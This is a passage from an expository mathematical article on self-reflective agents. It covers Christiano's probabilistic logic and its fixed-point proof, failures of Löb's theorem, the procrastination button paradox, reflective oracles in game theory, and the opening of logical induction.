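The numbers a and b may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the principle also covers one-sided claims such as "Pr("A") is below 1". It has a useful consequence for intervals that include their endpoints:

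if P(a ≤ Pr("A") ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(A) ≤ b.

For example, if P(A) were below a, the agent would be certain that Pr("A") was below a, so it could not give any probability to a higher value. The agent therefore gives zero probability to any estimate of its own probability that is wrong by a measurable amount. Campbell-Moore describes the principle as an approximate form of introspection.

### Why the values cannot be exact

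The exact version of reflection would require that if P(A) = a, then P(Pr("A") = a) = 1. Yudkowsky's example of a sentence that conflicts with this requirement is "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Formally, this is a sentence G that is equivalent to Pr("G") < 0.3.

An agent with exact self-knowledge cannot consistently assign any probability to G. If P(G) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of this, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.3 or more, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0.

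Outer reflection leaves exactly one value open:

1. Suppose P(G) < 0.3. Then the agent is certain that Pr("G") < 0.3, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) > 0.3. Then the agent is certain that Pr("G") > 0.3, so P(G) = 0, which is a contradiction.
3. Therefore P(G) = 0.3.

No further contradiction arises, because the agent does not know that Pr("G") is exactly 0.3. It knows only that Pr("G") lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.299 and 0.301, and so on. This also shows that P cannot take only the values 0 and 1, as the probabilities in the standard model of RKf do.

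Outer reflection can't be strengthened by changing "if" to "if and only if". Consider the sentence ρ, "I am not certain of ρ", which is equivalent to Pr("ρ") < 1. If P(ρ) were below 1, outer reflection would make the agent certain that Pr("ρ") < 1, and so certain of ρ, which is a contradiction. Hence P(ρ) = 1, and the agent is certain that Pr("ρ") < 1. The stronger principle would then imply that P(ρ) is below 1, contradicting P(ρ) = 1.

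The agent is thus certain of a strict inequality that is false. A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement compared this with "glut" theories of truth, which count too many sentences as true. One of the logic's inventors accepted this as a modest limitation, remarking that programmers do not rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either.

### The existence proof

Some assignment satisfies outer reflection for all sentences together, though this does not follow from ruling out contradictions for G and ρ. The proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's from functions that send each point to a single point to maps that send each point to a set of points. Kakutani's theorem gives conditions under which some point belongs to the set it is sent to.

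Here each point is a coherent distribution over the language with Pr. For a distribution P, let R(P) be the set of true reports about its values, meaning all sentences a < Pr("A") < b for which P(A) lies between a and b. The map sends P to the set F(P) of all coherent distributions that assign probability 1 to every sentence in R(P). Each member of F(P) therefore describes P accurately, but need not describe itself accurately. If P belongs to F(P), it describes itself accurately, which is outer reflection.

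Kakutani's theorem applies if the following conditions hold.

- *The space is compact and convex.* A distribution is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, with one number for each sentence. By a theorem of Andrey Tychonoff, the space of all such lists is compact, so every infinite sequence of lists has a subsequence that converges. The laws of coherence survive limits, and they also survive averaging two distributions.
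- *F(P) is never empty.* Take the standard numbers and interpret Pr as P itself. All the axioms of PA are true in this model, and so is every report in R(P). Giving probability 1 to the sentences true in the model and 0 to the rest yields a member of F(P).
- *F(P) is convex.* If two distributions are certain of every report in R(P), so is any average of them.
- *The map has a closed graph.* Suppose that the distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, that Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on approach Q, and that each Qₙ belongs to F(Pₙ). Then Q must belong to F(P). If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(A) once n is large enough. From then on Qₙ is certain that Pr("A") lies between a and b, so Q is certain of it too.

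The last condition is the reason for using open intervals. With exact values, each Qₙ would assign probability 1 to a slightly different number, and the limit Q might not assign probability 1 to the right one. The sentence G shows how the map avoids this problem.

| Value of P(G) | What the reports in R(P) settle | Values of G that F(P) allows |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | Pr("G") < 0.3 | only 1 |
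| exactly 0.3 | Pr("G") is within 1/n of 0.3, for every n | any value from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.3 | Pr("G") > 0.3 | only 0 |

With exact reports, the middle row would allow only the value 0. The graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, so there would be no fixed point. Open intervals fill the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 0.3.

The original theorem assumed that Pr did not occur in the axioms of S. This assumption would prevent the agent from using induction to reason about its own probabilities. But the model in the second condition interprets Pr as a function on the standard numbers, so induction also holds for formulas that contain Pr.

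The method resembles the consistency proof for truth in Łukasiewicz logic, which uses Brouwer's theorem to handle any finite number of T-sentences. Here, Kakutani's theorem handles every sentence at once because each point of the space is an entire distribution. The result still does not provide a standard model, because although the distribution is an ordinary function, the complete theories it gives weight to need not be true of the standard numbers.

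### Infinitely small doubts

Since P(G) = 0.3 and G is equivalent to Pr("G") < 0.3, the agent gives probability 0.3 to the claim that its probability for G is below 0.3. For every n, it is also certain that Pr("G") is less than 1/n away from 0.3, so it gives probability 0 to a shortfall of 1/10, 1/100 or any other definite size. It gives the remaining probability of 0.7 to the claim that Pr("G") is exactly 0.3 or exceeds it by a similarly tiny amount.

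For real numbers, anything below 0.3 is below it by at least 1/n for some n, and the agent knows this. Let D(n) be "Pr("G") is at most 0.3 − 1/n". Then:

- D(n) has probability 0 for each n.
- "For some n, D(n)" has probability 0.3.

This violates countable additivity, because the probability that one of the first n numbers has the property D is 0 for every n and so cannot approach 0.3. RKσ requires countable additivity and is ω-inconsistent as a result. In Christiano's logic, the ω-inconsistency is in the agent's beliefs. Except for a set of total weight 0, every complete theory that contains G also contains the statement that some n has the property D, along with separate statements that 0 does not have it, 1 does not have it, and so on. In a model of such a theory, the n that has D is a non-standard number, and Pr("G") differs from 0.3 by an infinitesimal.

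The agent is certain that Pr("ρ") is below 1, but for every positive integer n it gives probability 0 to Pr("ρ") being below 1 by 1/n or more. The complete theories that are ω-inconsistent therefore have total probability 1. The agent need not make mistakes about ordinary arithmetic, because the existence proof still works if S contains every truth of arithmetic, and the agent then knows all of them. But no arithmetical formula could define that agent's probabilities.

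A discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows that the weights on complete theories are countably additive. Countable additivity can still fail for sentences because a complete theory can contain "for some n, D(n)" without containing D(n) for any ordinary n. The theories that contain the general claim therefore have more total weight than the theories that contain an instance.

The example also shows that an agent can satisfy outer reflection, and so know its own probabilities almost perfectly, without deferring to them as van Fraassen's principle requires. Given that Pr("G") lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the agent's probability for G is 1, because the agent treats that condition and G as equivalent. Van Fraassen's principle would require a value between 0.2 and 0.3.

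### The agent cannot believe in its own reflection

Let R be the statement of inner reflection together with coherence: "Pr is coherent, and for all A, a and b, if a < Pr("A") < b, then Pr("a < Pr("A") < b") = 1". According to the *Walkthrough*, an agent that satisfies outer reflection cannot give R probability 1 without contradiction. A later, stronger result is that such an agent cannot give R any positive probability.

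The sentence G already limits the probability of R. The proof that P(G) = 0.3 used only coherence and reflection. R is the statement that Pr has both properties, so the agent's theory proves by the same argument that if R holds, then Pr("G") = 0.3. In that case Pr("G") is not below 0.3, so G is false. R therefore implies "not G", which has probability 0.7, so the probability of R is at most 0.7.

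A higher threshold gives a stricter limit. With 0.99 instead of 0.3, the probability of R can be at most 0.01. With ρ, the threshold is 1:

1. P(ρ) = 1, by outer reflection.
2. R implies that Pr("ρ") = 1, by the same argument inside the theory.
3. R implies "not ρ", from line 2, because ρ is equivalent to Pr("ρ") < 1.
4. P(R) is at most P(not ρ), which is 0.

The agent can still be certain that it is coherent, but it must then be certain that reflection fails, and it can identify ρ as an exception. It believes that Pr("ρ") is below 1, so reflection would require it to be certain of this, and therefore certain of ρ. But it believes that its probability for ρ is slightly below 1. From outside we can see that the agent does satisfy reflection, so its belief in this infinitesimal failure is false.

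Inner reflection is possible without outer reflection. Suppose an agent is certain that Pr is H, a distribution that satisfies outer reflection, and knows everything that follows. The agent correctly believes that H is coherent and reflective, but it mistakenly believes that H is its own distribution. H cannot be, because the agent's own probabilities are all 0 or 1.

The result ruled out one way for an agent to gain more self-trust. An agent that assigned its own reflection principle a small positive probability could have come to rely on it by conditioning on it, perhaps repeatedly, but this is impossible if the principle has probability 0.

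### Weaker principles

One proposal is to tolerate a definite error ε in the inner principle as well:

if a < Pr("A") < b, then Pr("a − ε < Pr("A") < b + ε") > 1 − ε.

The agent is certain of every instance of this. Suppose it gave positive probability to an exception. It would then give positive probability to "a < Pr("A") < b", so P(A) would lie between a and b, inclusive. By outer reflection, the agent would be certain that Pr("A") lies between a − ε and b + ε. By outer reflection again, it would be certain that its probability for that claim exceeds 1 − ε, so it could not give the exception positive probability.

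We would like the agent to be certain that the principle holds for all A, a and b. As with truth, this does not follow from being certain of each instance. Christiano reportedly had a proof that the general version is impossible for small enough ε. The surviving sketch constructs a liar-like sentence from a function with no approximate fixed point, but it may rule out only a slightly stronger principle.

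A different weakening requires only that the agent's estimates of its own estimates be right on average. If E(X) is the agent's expectation of a quantity X, then the agent's expected value of E("X") must equal E(X). In December 2015, a second argument from Kakutani's theorem showed that an agent can satisfy this principle for a suitable class of quantities and be certain that it does.

The condition on averages is much weaker than outer reflection. It would allow an agent to give G probability 0.5 while thinking it equally likely that Pr("G") is 0.2 and that it is 0.8, since these average to 0.5. G is true in the first case and false in the second. But this agent is wrongly certain that its probability for G is not 0.5. An agent can believe that it satisfies this condition because the condition allows large errors about its own probabilities, provided that they cancel out.

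### The button again

In the button story, each agent can leave the task to an identical agent that acts a moment later. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's logic fails this test. Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and so on all have the distribution P, and let Lₙ be the statement "some agent later than n presses the button". Agent n presses if and only if it assigns Lₙ a probability below 1, and the agents know this about one another.

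1. Suppose P(Lₙ₊₁) < 1. By outer reflection, agent n is certain that Pr("Lₙ₊₁") < 1. It is therefore certain that agent n+1 will press, so P(Lₙ) = 1.
2. Suppose P(Lₙ₊₁) = 1. An agent later than n+1 is also later than n, so again P(Lₙ) = 1.
3. P(Lₙ) = 1 for every n, so every agent waits.

The procrastination theorem needed an infinite sequence of theories, but here a single probability distribution is enough, and the agents only need to know their own probabilities up to an arbitrarily small error. Each agent is certain that a later agent will have a doubt and press. In fact no agent has a doubt, because each of these probabilities is exactly 1. The agents may believe that a later agent has an infinitesimal doubt, which outer reflection does not let them rule out.

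The problem remains if the agents act on less than certainty. Suppose each agent presses only if its probability for Lₙ is below 0.99. If P(Lₙ₊₁) is below 0.99, agent n is certain that the next agent will press, so it waits. If P(Lₙ₊₁) is at least 0.99, so is P(Lₙ), and agent n again waits.

The agents' knowledge of arithmetic doesn't matter either. Lₙ contains Pr, so even an agent that knows every truth of plain arithmetic can be certain of Lₙ. In FS, one could regard ω-inconsistency as a defect in the word "true" that doesn't affect the useful conclusions. But here the defect is in the vocabulary that describes what other agents will do, so the error changes how the agents act.

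### What happens to Löb's theorem

Outer reflection removes the obstacle that stopped proof-based agents. Stuart Armstrong asked in April 2013 whether Löb's theorem still holds if we replace "A is provable" with "A has probability at least 1 − a". Under the corresponding theorem, if the agent's theory proved "if Q has probability at least 1 − a, then Q", it would also prove Q.

Armstrong's counterexample takes Q to be 0=1 and needs only one law of probability, that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. If the theory includes this law, it proves that Pr("0=1") is 0, so it refutes the claim that 0=1 has probability at least 1 − a, for every a below 1. Since a false condition implies anything, the theory proves "if 0=1 has probability at least 1 − a, then 0=1", but it does not prove 0=1.

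With provability, the same conditional is the statement that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the theory cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. A probabilistic agent can adopt the rule that it never believes contradictions. It can even be certain that every theorem of S has probability 1, and therefore that S is consistent. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem because the agent's certainties are not the theorems of any theory with mechanically checkable axioms.

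The usual proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at the counterpart of P3, the principle that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. The probabilistic version of this step loses a little precision. If A has probability at least 1 − a, the agent can be certain only that A has probability at least 1 − a − b, for any b above 0. The proof works only if b is 0, because the sentence it uses must refer to exactly the same threshold at the beginning and the end.

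In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, Maurmann (2014) traces this to the difference between open and closed intervals. Let C be equivalent to "if Pr("C") > 0, then Pr("A") = 1".

1. Suppose P(C) > 0. By outer reflection, the agent is certain that Pr("C") > 0.
2. The agent gives C positive probability, and C together with line 1 implies that Pr("A") = 1. So it gives "Pr("A") = 1" positive probability.
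3. P(A) = 1, by the consequence of outer reflection for closed intervals.

This shows that if P(C) > 0, then P(A) = 1, which is the conditional that C expresses about Pr. The next step in Löb's proof would be to conclude that the agent accepts C. But C is equivalent to "Pr("C") = 0 or Pr("A") = 1", which requires exact values, so outer reflection does not make the agent certain of it. If P(A) < 1, the agent assigns C probability 0, even though C is then true of the agent's actual probabilities.

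The failure of Löb's theorem also leaves the probability of some self-supporting sentences undetermined. Let τ be equivalent to "Pr("τ") > 1/2". Outer reflection rules out every value of Pr("τ") except 0, 1/2 and 1, but it doesn't determine which of these is correct. For a sentence equivalent to its own provability, Löb's theorem shows that the sentence is provable.

### Choosing between actions

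Another weakness appears when an agent makes decisions. Many decision theories compare actions by the utility the agent would expect if it learned that it had chosen each one. In a comment on Yudkowsky's announcement, a reader gives an example of how outer reflection can permit a bad choice.

Let G′ be equivalent to Pr("G′") < 0.1, so P(G′) = 0.1. The agent can take either a certain payment of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 if G′ is false and nothing if it is true. The gamble has an expected value of 9. Suppose, however, that the agent takes the 5 and is certain that it will, so its probability for taking the gamble is 0. Outer reflection permits the agent to believe that this probability is a positive infinitesimal.

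The probability of G′ given the gamble is the probability of both divided by the probability of the gamble. These two probabilities are now infinitesimal, and their ratio can be any number from 0 to 1. If the ratio is 0.6, the gamble appears to be worth only 4, so the agent takes the 5, as it expected to.

If the agent's beliefs had to satisfy reflection even on the supposition that it takes the gamble, then on that supposition it would know its own probabilities and calculations. It might then find that the gamble was not its best option, even though the supposition is that it chose the gamble. Another participant in the discussion therefore suggested calculating the expected payoff of each action directly, without conditioning on the agent choosing it. Groups of agents that calculate this way would play the equilibria of classical game theory, which brings back unwelcome results such as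 mutual defection in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

### The first claims and a definable version

MIRI announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, but the theorem still holds, since Pr is not a truth predicate and does not satisfy the T-schema. The original paper concluded that Tarski's result arises, in a way, only because complete certainty requires "infinite precision". That fairly describes how the logic avoids the liar paradox. It is less reassuring for an agent, because the button and the gamble show that infinitesimal errors can have large effects on what the agent does.

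In his announcement, Yudkowsky called the result a possible "fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem but was more cautious about applications. He stressed that the proof was non-constructive, meaning it shows that a suitable distribution exists but not how to compute one. No one had yet described a self-modifying agent that used the logic, and Yudkowsky did not regard the Löbian obstacle as solved.

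A reader also objected that nobody had shown that P is definable in the agent's own language. If P is definable only in a richer language, the logic may have reintroduced Tarski's hierarchy unnoticed. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, answers this objection by replacing the symbol Pr with an arithmetical formula that defines P. P satisfies outer reflection for that formula.

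The difficulty is that S may now prove things about Pr. In the original existence proof, F(P) was never empty because S placed no restrictions on Pr. If S can rule out some behaviour of the defined distribution, the fixed-point argument may fail. The construction prevents this with a procedure that refers to itself:

1. Search for a proof in S that the distribution does not behave in some particular way, where a way of behaving places finitely many of its values in given intervals. If there is such a proof, behave in exactly that way.
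2. If there is none, list the sentences of a complete theory which says that a symbol like Pr is coherent and reflective. Read off the real numbers that this theory assigns to each sentence, ignoring infinitesimal differences.

If S is consistent, it never triggers the first step. Suppose S proved that the distribution does not behave in a certain way. S could then also prove which such proof comes first, and therefore that the distribution does behave in the way this first proof excludes, which is a contradiction. So S rules out no finite pattern of behaviour, Kakutani's theorem applies as before, and the second step starts from a consistent theory.

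A computer could carry out both steps if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will eventually stop. Equivalently, an ordinary program can produce estimates that converge to each probability. The distributions that Mercier and colleagues construct are equally hard to compute, so self-reflection adds no difficulty by this measure. No program can compute such a distribution to a known accuracy, since that is impossible even when the distribution only has to be coherent.

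The drawback is that S can prove almost nothing about the distribution. It cannot prove that the distribution is both coherent and reflective. If it could, the agent would believe R, because the agent believes every theorem of S. A commenter found this acceptable as long as the agent held no unshakeable false beliefs about its own distribution, because the agent could learn about itself by observation.

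But it does hold such beliefs, because ρ is now a sentence of plain arithmetic and P(ρ) = 1 as before. ρ is false, because it means that this probability is below 1. The agent is certain of an arithmetical falsehood about itself, and it cannot correct the mistake by conditioning on the truth, because it gives the truth probability 0. Likewise, in the button example, once Pr is an arithmetical formula, "some later agent presses" is a false sentence of arithmetic that every agent is certain of.

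An agent also gets little guidance about what to believe today from computing a distribution in the limit. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out that a coherent distribution over PA already gives probability 1 to the correct output of every program that halts. An agent still waiting for a program to finish needs probabilities for the program's possible outputs, and convergence guarantees very little about the agent's probabilities in the meantime.

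## Reflective oracles

Christiano's logic assigns a probability to every sentence of its language, so the agent is certain of some falsehoods about itself. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers a narrower range of questions. A program can call it to find out how likely a given program is to output 1, even one that calls the same oracle. Agents with such an oracle can predict equally powerful agents, but they may still put off pressing the button forever.

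Fallenstein (2014), in the post *Topological truth predicates*, began with a restricted truth predicate for pairs of sentences that cannot both be true. It takes the value 0 if the first sentence is true, 1 if the second is, and any value from 0 to 1 if neither is. The sentences must also be such that, whenever one of them is true, finitely many of the predicate's values, each known to within some margin, are enough to make it true. In a comment on the post, Christiano described a version with programs instead of sentences, which he and Jessica Taylor had worked out in April 2013. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) developed this version in *Reflective Oracles*.

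### A program that contradicts the oracle

A query consists of a program M and a rational number p from 0 to 1. The program can toss coins and call the oracle. Suppose for now that it is certain to stop and output 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it answers every such query as follows:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is 0.
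- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Each call is independent of the others, even if a program repeats the same query.

Let D be a program that queries the oracle about whether D itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, the diagonal lemma's counterpart for programs, lets D refer to its own code.

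1. Suppose D outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. Then the oracle always answers 1, so D always outputs 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose D outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. Then the oracle always answers 0, so D always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. Therefore D outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer at random here, and if it answers 1 half the time, D does output 1 half the time.

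If D asks about the threshold 0.3 instead, it outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. The sentence G in Christiano's logic also had probability 0.3, but the agent had to give some probability to an infinitesimal error. With a reflective oracle, a program can estimate another program's probability to any accuracy by querying different thresholds, but no answer establishes that the probability is exactly 0.3.

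A program that queries the oracle about itself at the threshold 1/2 and outputs the answer has the same three solutions as the corresponding sentence in Christiano's logic: 0, 1/2 and 1. For each solution, there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

The existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem, like the proof for Christiano's logic. We start by guessing the probability that each query is answered 1 and the probability that each program outputs 1, and then correct the guess. The corrected number for a query is 1 if the program's guessed probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The corrected number for a program is the average of the guessed numbers for the states it could be in one step later. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some guess is among its own corrections, and that guess describes a reflective oracle.

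The proof also covers programs that may never stop. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.4 to 0.5. For a program that never stops, the oracle may use any number from 0 to 1.

### Predicting equals

An agent with an ordinary oracle, such as a halting oracle, can predict every program without an oracle, but not every program with the same oracle. The same problem affects Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that predicts a sequence by considering every program that could be producing it and giving more weight to shorter ones. Taylor (2015), in *Forum Digest*, points out that the method loses its guarantee of accuracy if the environment contains the predictor, because the environment is then uncomputable. A stronger oracle of the usual kind does not help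 because, according to Kusum (2026) in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, it enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger class is again too hard to compute with that oracle.

With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses it considers. For each hypothesis, the predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it. Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. The reflective predictor succeeds because its class contains the hypothesis "the even bits follow the rule, and the odd bits have the probabilities this predictor gives them". If the predictor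 kept doing worse than this hypothesis on the even bits, the probability it gives the sequence would eventually fall below the fixed fraction of the hypothesis's probability.

An agent can also use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the agent values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. Let E be a program that simulates the result of each action and outputs 1 with probability

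(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2,

which is 0.375 here. The agent asks whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and takes the action whose number it gets as the answer, in this case action 0. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and either answer will do. The agent makes only one call, so two agents can reason about each other without simulating each other in an endless loop.

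In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other perfectly, the loser would always want to switch. With a reflective oracle, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2, which leaves the other indifferent between heads and tails. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers at the threshold.

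Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would do better by changing only their own strategy. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it, so the oracle determines which equilibrium they play. In the prisoner's dilemma they defect, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

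### A grain of truth

So far the agents have known the game and each other's programs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who must learn how their opponents behave in a repeated game. They showed that such players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, used reflective oracles to construct one.

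Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) give a fuller version in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their main theorem is that there are limit-computable strategies that converge to best responses to each other in any computable game between players who use them. For any ε above 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1 as the game goes on. The game may be one infinitely long interaction with no repeated rounds, and the players need not know its rules at the start, or even that there are other players.

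These agents explore by *Thompson sampling*. From time to time, an agent picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that always took the action with the highest expected value might wrongly believe that exploring was dangerous and never find out. Wyeth and colleagues show that in repeated games with known payoffs, agents without this forced exploration also approach an equilibrium.

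John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet several reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that for every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program on the list therefore differs from it at some step.

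The theorem guarantees that agents respond well to each other, but the outcome may still be bad for everyone. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, notes that two such agents need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium. All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents, but reasonable for a single agent predicting itself. They apply their construction to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its future actions from a model of its own behaviour instead of planning them. With a reflective oracle, the agent's actual strategy is among those it considers possible.

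*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also builds on reflective oracles and has agents predict their own actions together with the rest of the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. It can therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues would defect.

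### Computable in the limit

Limit-computable means, as it did for probability distributions, that a program's estimates converge but need not come with a bound on the error. Wyeth and colleagues describe a search that computes a reflective oracle in this sense:

1. At stage k, write down a table of answers to the first k queries, with each probability a multiple of 1/2^k.
2. Run the programs in those queries for k steps, using the table as the oracle, and check that nothing contradicts the table.
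3. If the table passes, extend it to k+1 queries, changing the earlier answers by at most 1/2^(k+1). If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

The search returns to each stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when. An agent that acts on the current table may be relying on answers that the search later discards, perhaps after a contradiction that takes a million steps to appear. The number of possible tables also grows extremely fast with the number of queries. For ten queries there are already more than 10^30, although the checks eliminate many of them.

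Limit-computability is still an achievement for such a general agent. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, is not limit-computable, though a version within ε of optimal is. In his thesis, Leike calls the grain of truth solution "purely theoretical" but suggests that approximating it could lead to practical methods.

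### The button with an oracle

Let agent n be a program that outputs 1 if it presses the button and 0 if it waits. Let Bₙ be a program that outputs 1 if agent n or any later agent presses. Agent n queries the oracle about Bₙ₊₁ with threshold 1 and presses if the answer is 0. If a later press is not certain, the answer must be 0, so the agent presses. If a later press is certain, the probability equals the threshold, so the oracle may give either answer and the agent may press or wait.

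Bₙ cannot simply run all the later agents, because it would never stop if none of them pressed. Instead it runs agent n and uses the oracle to narrow down the probability that Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1, until it can toss a coin with that probability. Write aₙ for the probability that agent n presses and bₙ for the probability that Bₙ outputs 1. Two conditions must hold for every n:

- If bₙ₊₁ < 1, then aₙ = 1.
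- bₙ = 1 − (1 − aₙ)(1 − bₙ₊₁).

If bₙ₊₁ is below 1, agent n presses, so bₙ is 1. If bₙ₊₁ is 1, then bₙ is 1 by the second condition. So bₙ = 1 for every n. The first condition then never applies, and the second holds for any values of aₙ, so the oracle can assign any probability to each individual press.

| Probability that agents 1, 2, 3, ... press | Oracle's probability that someone presses | Actual probability that someone presses |
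|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, ... | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ... | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1 | about 0.71 |
| 0, 0, 0, ... | 1 | 0 |

In Christiano's logic every agent had to wait, but here some oracles make them all press. This depends on the threshold being exactly 1. If the agents instead wait whenever the probability of a later press is above 0.99, the same reasoning shows that every bₙ is at least 0.99 and that at most one agent can have any chance of pressing.

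### Several solutions that support themselves

The mistake in the last row of the table arises without non-standard numbers. If nobody presses, the second condition reduces to bₙ = bₙ₊₁, which any constant satisfies, much as the truth-teller can consistently be either true or false. The agents would press if the constant were below 1, so they all wait only if it is 1, which is also the value that makes waiting seem safe. Each bₙ is correct given the next one, but no program in the sequence checks the value against an actual press.

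Letting Bₙ run the agents in turn and output 1 at the first press would not restore that check. If nobody presses, the program never stops, so the oracle may again answer as if the program outputs 1 with probability 1.

Fallenstein suggested admitting only utility functions that are continuous in the agents' actions, which means that sufficiently late actions can change total utility only slightly. Discounting has this effect, as it did for agents that act on proof. If a press now is worth 1 and each step of delay halves that, waiting is worth at most 1/2 whatever the oracle answers, so the agent presses. The agents also can't go on expecting a press that never comes. If nobody ever presses, the value at each step is half the value at the next, and since no value exceeds 1, they must all be 0.

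Wyeth and colleagues already assume discounting of this kind, so their theorem does not cover an agent that only wants the button pressed eventually. The dispute over infinite horizons is partly about whether such an agent should have to care about delay.

Discounting also leaves other self-supporting solutions. Suppose two agents each receive 1 if they choose the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. The self-supporting solutions are that both choose heads, both choose tails, or each chooses at random with equal odds. When they choose at random, they match only half the time, but neither can do better by changing only its own choice, and some reflective oracle makes them play this way. Discounting doesn't rule this out because it only limits the importance of late events, and this game has none.

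## Logical induction

A program can compute a reflective oracle, or the definable version of Christiano's distribution, only in the limit, and nothing ensures that its estimates are good at any earlier stage. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies those earlier estimates. It describes an ordinary program that gives probabilities to finitely many sentences each day and revises them as more proofs come in. The program keeps classical logic and learns what its own current probabilities are, with errors that shrink towards zero.

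Logical induction deals with logical uncertainty, the kind that thinking alone can remove. Someone who knows the definition of π may not know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. A coherent distribution over PA can't express this doubt, because it already gives the right answer probability 1. Searching for a proof within a fixed limit can't express it either, because the search only finds a proof or fails to find one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to give such undecided statements something like a probability.

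### A market in sentences

Suppose a market opens once a day and trades shares in sentences. A share in A is worth 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false, so we can read a price of 0.75 as a probability of 0.75. Let Pₙ(A) be the price of A on day n. A slow theorem prover outputs the theorems of some theory such as PA. By day n, for example, it may have output every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

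A trader is a program that writes an order for each day. Its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the usual definition of an efficient program. The order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price changes the number of shares only slightly.

The prover will never settle some sentences, so shares in them may never pay out. We therefore value a trader's holdings in every *world* that the published theorems still allow, where a world makes each sentence true or false and respects "not", "and" and "or". A trader *exploits* the market if its losses have a fixed limit in all the worlds allowed at the time, while its possible gains have no limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader exploits it.

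Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 0.5 and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 100, the trader has risked at most 50, and from then on it gains 0.5 a day with certainty. Its profit grows without limit while its risk stays bounded, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3 cost 5 in total. Once the prover publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining world.

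Under the classical Dutch book argument, an agent must be logically omniscient to avoid a guaranteed loss, because a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the agent doesn't can guarantee a profit. The logical induction criterion relaxes this requirement. A logical inductor has to withstand only betting strategies that an efficient program can carry out, and it may lose a limited amount to each of them while it learns.

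### How the algorithm sets prices

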